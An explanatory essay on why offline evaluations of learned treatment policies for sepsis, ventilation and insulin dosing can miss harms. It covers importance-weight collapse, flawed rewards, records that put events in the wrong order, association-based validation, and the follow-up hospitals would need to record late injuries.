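Researchers usually test a learned policy on past records with the same kind of reward that trained it, so the test also misses any harm the reward leaves out. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) scored its policy on 6,928 held-out patients with a reward copied from earlier work, which combines death with changes in the SOFA organ-failure score. *EHR-MPC* (2026), another sepsis project, scored its policies on changes in SOFA alone. Neither score would change if a patient survived but lost a hand.

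An obvious repair is to count the harm separately. Weighted importance sampling estimates a policy's value as

$$\hat V = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $G_i$ is the return of patient $i$ and $w_i$ is their weight, which is large if their care resembled the new policy. Replace $G_i$ with 1 for patients who lost a finger and 0 for everyone else, and the same formula estimates how many patients would lose a finger under the new policy. Nobody has to retrain anything. But someone must have recorded the fingers, and enough patients must have a substantial weight.

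### How many patients does an estimate use?

A patient's weight is a product with one factor per decision, so it can grow or shrink quickly. Suppose doctors choose a high or a low dose at each step, each half the time, whatever the patient's condition. The new policy would choose the high dose 80% of the time. Each high dose in the record then multiplies the weight by 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6, and each low dose multiplies it by 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. Twelve decisions allow 4,096 sequences of doses, so imagine 4,096 patients, one for each.

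The *effective sample size* is roughly the number of equally weighted patients who would give an equally precise estimate:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

| Decisions per patient | Largest weight | Effective sample size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.6 | 3,012 |
| 4 | 6.6 | 1,197 |
| 8 | 43 | 350 |
| 12 | 281 | 102 |

After 12 decisions, or two days of four-hour steps, 79 of the 4,096 patients have more than half of the total weight. If one patient in 400 loses fingers, the records contain about ten such patients. Assuming the injuries are unrelated to the dose, there is an 82% chance that none of the ten is among the 79, so the estimated injury rate will probably be too low. If one of the ten has the largest weight, the estimate will be about 7%, nearly 30 times too high.

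Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, show the same problem in real records. They used 18,377 intensive-care stays, kept 15% (about 2,750) for the final test, and trained policies with four step lengths. The reward was 100 for survival and 0 for death, and they didn't discount it in the test, so the estimated value is a survival percentage, which was 94.1% for the doctors.

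| Length of one step | Effective sample size | Estimated survival | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 48 | 95.8% | 93.5–97.9% |
| 2 hours | 81 | 95.2% | 92.6–97.1% |
| 4 hours | 162 | 94.9% | 92.5–96.7% |
| 8 hours | 306 | 94.1% | 92.0–95.7% |

At the doctors' mortality rate, an effective sample of 48 patients contains about three deaths. Effective sample sizes in the table rise with step length partly because Sun and Tang set a higher minimum for longer steps (40, 60, 145 and 275) when selecting policies. But the maximum among the candidate policies also rose, from about 80 for one-hour steps to over 350 for eight-hour steps.

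Sun and Tang also tested each policy on records with step lengths other than its own, and concluded that policies with one-hour and two-hour steps performed best overall. The evidence for this is thin, because every interval in the table includes the doctors' 94.1%.

They also found that estimated survival was close to 100% for the candidates with the smallest effective samples. In one of the mixed tests, a policy trained with eight-hour steps had an estimated survival of 96.9%, based on an effective sample of 2.2 patients. A researcher who chooses a policy only by its estimated survival is therefore likely to pick one with hardly any evidence behind it.

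Following patients for longer doesn't by itself make this worse. A designer can attach the outcome at day 90 to 18 early decisions, as in the AI Clinician, and each weight still has only 18 factors. The collapse happens when the policy keeps choosing treatments for months, as it would for diabetes or epilepsy. Sun and Tang's records ended at most 52 hours after the onset of sepsis, so later injuries could not be detected at any step length.

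Researchers often limit the weights to make the estimate more stable. *EHR-MPC* caps the factor for each step at 10, but three steps at the cap can still produce a weight of 1,000. A lower cap would reduce the influence of the patients whose care most resembled the new policy, even though their records are the most informative about it.

Another common method combines the weights with a regression model. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) uses a reward of +1 or −1 at the end of each stay, so every policy's true value lies within that range, but it warns that the estimates can fall outside it. It also points out that a policy identical to the researchers' model of the doctors gets the maximum effective sample size, 500 out of 500 in its test. The policy would get the same result even if that model were wrong. A large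 effective sample size makes an estimate steadier but doesn't remove its bias.

### Better scores for a worse policy

In *Position*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) ran more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset. The algorithms' performance varied significantly with the evaluation method and with how the researchers set up the decision problem. For some combinations of evaluation method and reward, policies that chose treatments at random beat the learned ones.

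A result like that could mean that either the learned policy or the test is bad. The weights make a bad test plausible. A random policy gives each of 25 dose combinations a probability of 4%. If doctors chose a particular combination only 0.5% of the time, each use of it multiplies a patient's weight by eight, and the policy's score can depend on whether a few unusually treated people survived. Luo and colleagues criticise the field for leaving out simple baselines. Including them would at least expose the problem.

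A study from August 2026 compared two sepsis policies on two standard measures and then checked how they behaved. Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, trained both on MIMIC-III. One, MedDT, learned to imitate doctors' doses and could see the patient's earlier doses. The other, HCT-RL, could not see earlier doses, and its training also rewarded good outcomes. MedDT came out ahead on both measures:

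| | MedDT | HCT-RL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average squared difference from doctors' doses (lower is better) | 0.0098 | 0.0742 |
| Value from fitted Q-evaluation (higher is better) | 65.29 ± 1.10 | 63.43 ± 0.84 |

Ren and Liao then took the test patients' records and changed only the lactate, setting it to 15 levels from low to extremely high. Guidelines call for more intensive treatment as lactate rises. HCT-RL raised its combined dose of fluid and vasopressor by about 10% over the range. MedDT lowered its dose by about 15% at moderate to high levels, then raised it partway back at the extremes. On a second database, MedDT also gave less vasopressor for low blood pressure with a fast heartbeat and high lactate than for low blood pressure alone.

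Ren and Liao attribute this to MedDT copying the care of dying patients. When doctors and families decide to stop life-prolonging treatment, doses fall while lactate is often very high, and the records have no label for the decision. This is plausible, but they couldn't confirm it without the labels. Changing only lactate also creates patients unlike any in the data, which may itself make a model behave oddly.

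The error margins of the two fitted Q-evaluation results just overlap, so it's fairer to conclude that the method failed to detect the problem than that it favored the worse policy.

Checks like this take few resources and can be done without waiting for an outcome. But they compare a policy with current guidelines, so they can't find a harm that the guidelines allow. In another check, Ren and Liao added random noise to patients' creatinine and treated any change in dose as a fault, reasoning that creatinine isn't critical to blood pressure. But a policy that might prevent delayed harm by protecting the kidneys ought to respond to creatinine, so this check would count against it.

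The same technique could test whether a policy accounts for the risk of limb injury. A researcher could raise the patient's cumulative vasopressor dose from one day's worth to three, keep the other measurements the same, and see whether the policy becomes less likely to continue the drug. This would work only if the recorded state included the cumulative dose, as the health apps' state includes dosage.

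### Records that put events in the wrong order

Even a harm that the reward includes can be missed if the records obscure the order of events. Most projects divide a patient's stay into equal windows and average the measurements in each one. Suppose a nurse starts a vasopressor at 9 am and the window runs from 8 am to noon. The average blood pressure for that window mostly reflects readings taken after the drug was started. If the algorithm treats this average as the reason for the decision, it learns from data in which doctors appear to give vasopressors to people whose pressure is nearly normal.

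Tang, Yao and colleagues studied this kind of misalignment in *Off by a beat*, a May 2026 paper on sepsis. Test records prepared in the same way would hide the fault, because the policy would again receive measurements taken after the treatment began, which don't yet exist when a treatment is chosen at the bedside. The recommended fix is to pair each treatment with measurements from the window before it, as Sun and Tang did.

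The fix can cause a different error. Say a patient's glucose falls to 58 mg/dl at 10:20 am and a nurse stops the insulin at 10:28. With four-hour windows, the algorithm receives normal readings from 4 to 8 am, then a cut in insulin, then low glucose. The low reading prompted the cut but appears to result from it.

In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) measured how often this happens among 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions. They found 39,342 cases in which high glucose led to more insulin and 2,049 in which low glucose led to less. The insulin change typically came 14 minutes after a high reading and 8 minutes after a low one. Even with one-hour windows, more than 70% of these pairs fell within a single window and so appeared in the wrong order. This is close to the expected rate, since two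 events 14 minutes apart fall in the same clock hour about 77% of the time and in the same four-hour window about 94% of the time.

Frost and colleagues then tested the consequences in a simulator of type 1 diabetes with 30 virtual patients, using 18 for training, 6 for tuning and 6 for the final test. A trained program stood in for a competent but imperfect clinician, adjusting insulin at random intervals of ten minutes to two hours for up to 48 hours per episode. They prepared the program's records in four ways: with the true intervals, as a separate decision every ten minutes, in two-hour windows and in four-hour windows. They trained three algorithms on each version 50 times and tested the resulting policies on the six test patients.

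Policies trained on the true intervals did best. Every policy trained on four-hour windows did worse than the simulated clinician whose records it had learned from, and up to 60% worse than the policies trained on the true intervals. Fitted Q-evaluation was reasonably accurate when the records had the true intervals, but with two-hour or four-hour windows it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved.

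The test missed the harm because it used the same distorted records as the training, not because a term was missing from the reward. The reward penalised high and low glucose, and subtracted another 10,000 points if glucose became so extreme that the episode had to end.

The simulator probably exaggerates the effect for some kinds of treatment. The simulated clinician made a decision every 65 minutes on average, so a four-hour window merged nearly four decisions, and their timing did not depend on how ill the patient was. Real doctors act sooner when a patient deteriorates. Frost and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Still, four-hour windows are standard in sepsis research, and 43 of the 50 studies in their review of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare regrouped their data into regular intervals.

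### Better outcomes for patients whose doctors agreed

Another way to test a policy is to check whether patients did better when their doctors happened to treat them as the policy would have. VentPilot, published in October 2026, is a system that recommends ventilator settings. It learned from past stays and from the preferences of intensive-care doctors. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026), a commentary by a researcher whose group works on similar methods, reports the main results. The developers trained the system on data from 3,002 adults. Among 283 other patients at a hospital in Seoul, those whose care more closely resembled its recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days. Among 1,011 patients at the Mayo Clinic in the United States, the difference was 3.1 days.

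The differences are large, and finding one at a second hospital in another country is encouraging. But nobody in the study received treatment guided by VentPilot. As with the sedation policies described earlier, doctors may have agreed with the system more often about patients who were likely to do well anyway.

That could produce the whole effect. Suppose half the patients have lungs that recover easily and average 20 ventilator-free days, while the other half average 10, whatever settings anyone chooses. Doctors agree with the system for 75% of the easy patients and 25% of the difficult ones. The patients whose doctors agreed then average 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 10 = 17.5 days, and the rest average 12.5. The system therefore appears to add five ventilator-free days, even though it has no effect. VentPilot's developers weighted the comparison to adjust for differences between patients, but weighting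 can only correct for differences that appear in the records.

They also reported that fitted Q-evaluation scored the system higher than the doctors. That score is based on the study's own reward, so it can't confirm the extra days.

Ventilator-free days also miss some harms. Researchers usually count the days in the first 28 on which a patient is alive and off the ventilator, and give zero to anyone who dies. A patient who comes off the ventilator on day 5 with failing kidneys scores the same as one who comes off that day and goes home well.

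Earlier ventilation systems had the same kind of support. *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning model for ventilation control* found that patients waking from general anaesthesia had worse outcomes the further their actual ventilation was from the model's choice. *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm* describes VentAI, a 2021 system with an estimated return of 83.3, compared with 51.1 for doctors. VentAI chose small breaths of 5 to 7.5 ml per kilogram about three times as often as doctors did. That recommendation deserves some confidence, mostly because the ARDS Network had tested small breaths in a randomised trial two decades earlier.

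### What have trials in patients shown?

Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies published between 2016 and 2026 and found that 45 had tested their policies only on past records and two had used a simulator. The other three had tried them on people. Wang and colleagues (2023) ran what they called a proof-of-concept trial of a system for controlling blood sugar in type 2 diabetes. Gao and colleagues (2023) tested a system for adjusting electrical brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease. Fan and colleagues (2026) ran what they called a pilot feasibility study of a system for treating incontinence after prostate surgery.

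The review covers only systems that learned from existing health records, so it leaves out some trials of learned policies, such as the 70-day Oralytics trial. The only harm included in that trial's reward was the burden of messages.

Blood sugar, tremor and bladder control are sensible places to start because they respond to treatment fairly quickly. For the same reason, a trial can succeed on these measures without revealing anything about eye damage ten years later. Small trials can't rule out rare injuries either. If a drug injures one patient in 400, researchers have to treat about 1,200 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

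NICE-SUGAR is a better example of how to test a dosing policy, even though its insulin algorithm used fixed rules rather than learned ones. The trial was large and long enough to detect the extra deaths under tight glucose control. A trial with a few dozen patients and a week of glucose readings would have made the tighter target look successful.

Before any trial, hospitals can run the system on data from current patients without showing its advice to anyone. This would expose errors of timing, because the system would have only the measurements available at that moment. It would not reveal delayed injuries, because the system's advice would not affect anyone's treatment.

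### What follow-up would need to record

If a hospital starts using a learned policy for vasopressors, its ordinary records won't be enough to find late injuries. For each decision, it should save what the system recommended, whether the doctor saw the recommendation, what dose the patient received and the exact times. Without the recommendation, nobody can later tell whether following the advice or ignoring it caused the harm. Doctors should also record when they switch a patient to comfort care, so that the next version of the system doesn't learn from the falling doses that follow.

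Someone then has to examine the patients. For those given vasopressors, that means checking their hands and feet during the stay, at discharge and at day 90, and recording any amputation. Detecting kidney damage requires a blood test a few months later. Follow-up should take place the same number of days after admission for everyone, including patients who moved to another hospital, and the hospital should report how many patients it couldn't reach.

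The check has to be routine, because patients who come back on their own are not typical. Suppose 40 of 1,000 survivors have lasting kidney damage. If half of those 40 return for a blood test, but only a tenth of the other 960 do, the hospital will find damage in 20 of 116 tests, or 17%, when the true rate is 4%. A policy that changed which patients returned would change the measured rate even if it harmed nobody.

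The hospital also needs a comparison. Several hospitals could adopt the system on randomly chosen dates, so that those still waiting show what happens without it. They could also set a simple alarm for a rise in injuries. Suppose the hospitals together give vasopressors to 4,000 patients a year and normally see ten limb injuries. They would see 16 or more by chance in about one year in 20, so 16 is a reasonable threshold for investigating. If the new policy doubled the true rate, they would reach 16 in about 84% of years.

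Even this alarm is slow, because with 90 days of follow-up the first year's results take 15 months to complete. By then, another 1,000 or so patients have received vasopressors under the same policy. The alarm also depends on knowing that the normal number is ten. At the higher of the two injury rates quoted earlier, the normal number would be 144. To find out what is normal, the hospitals would have to start counting at least a year before they switched the system on.
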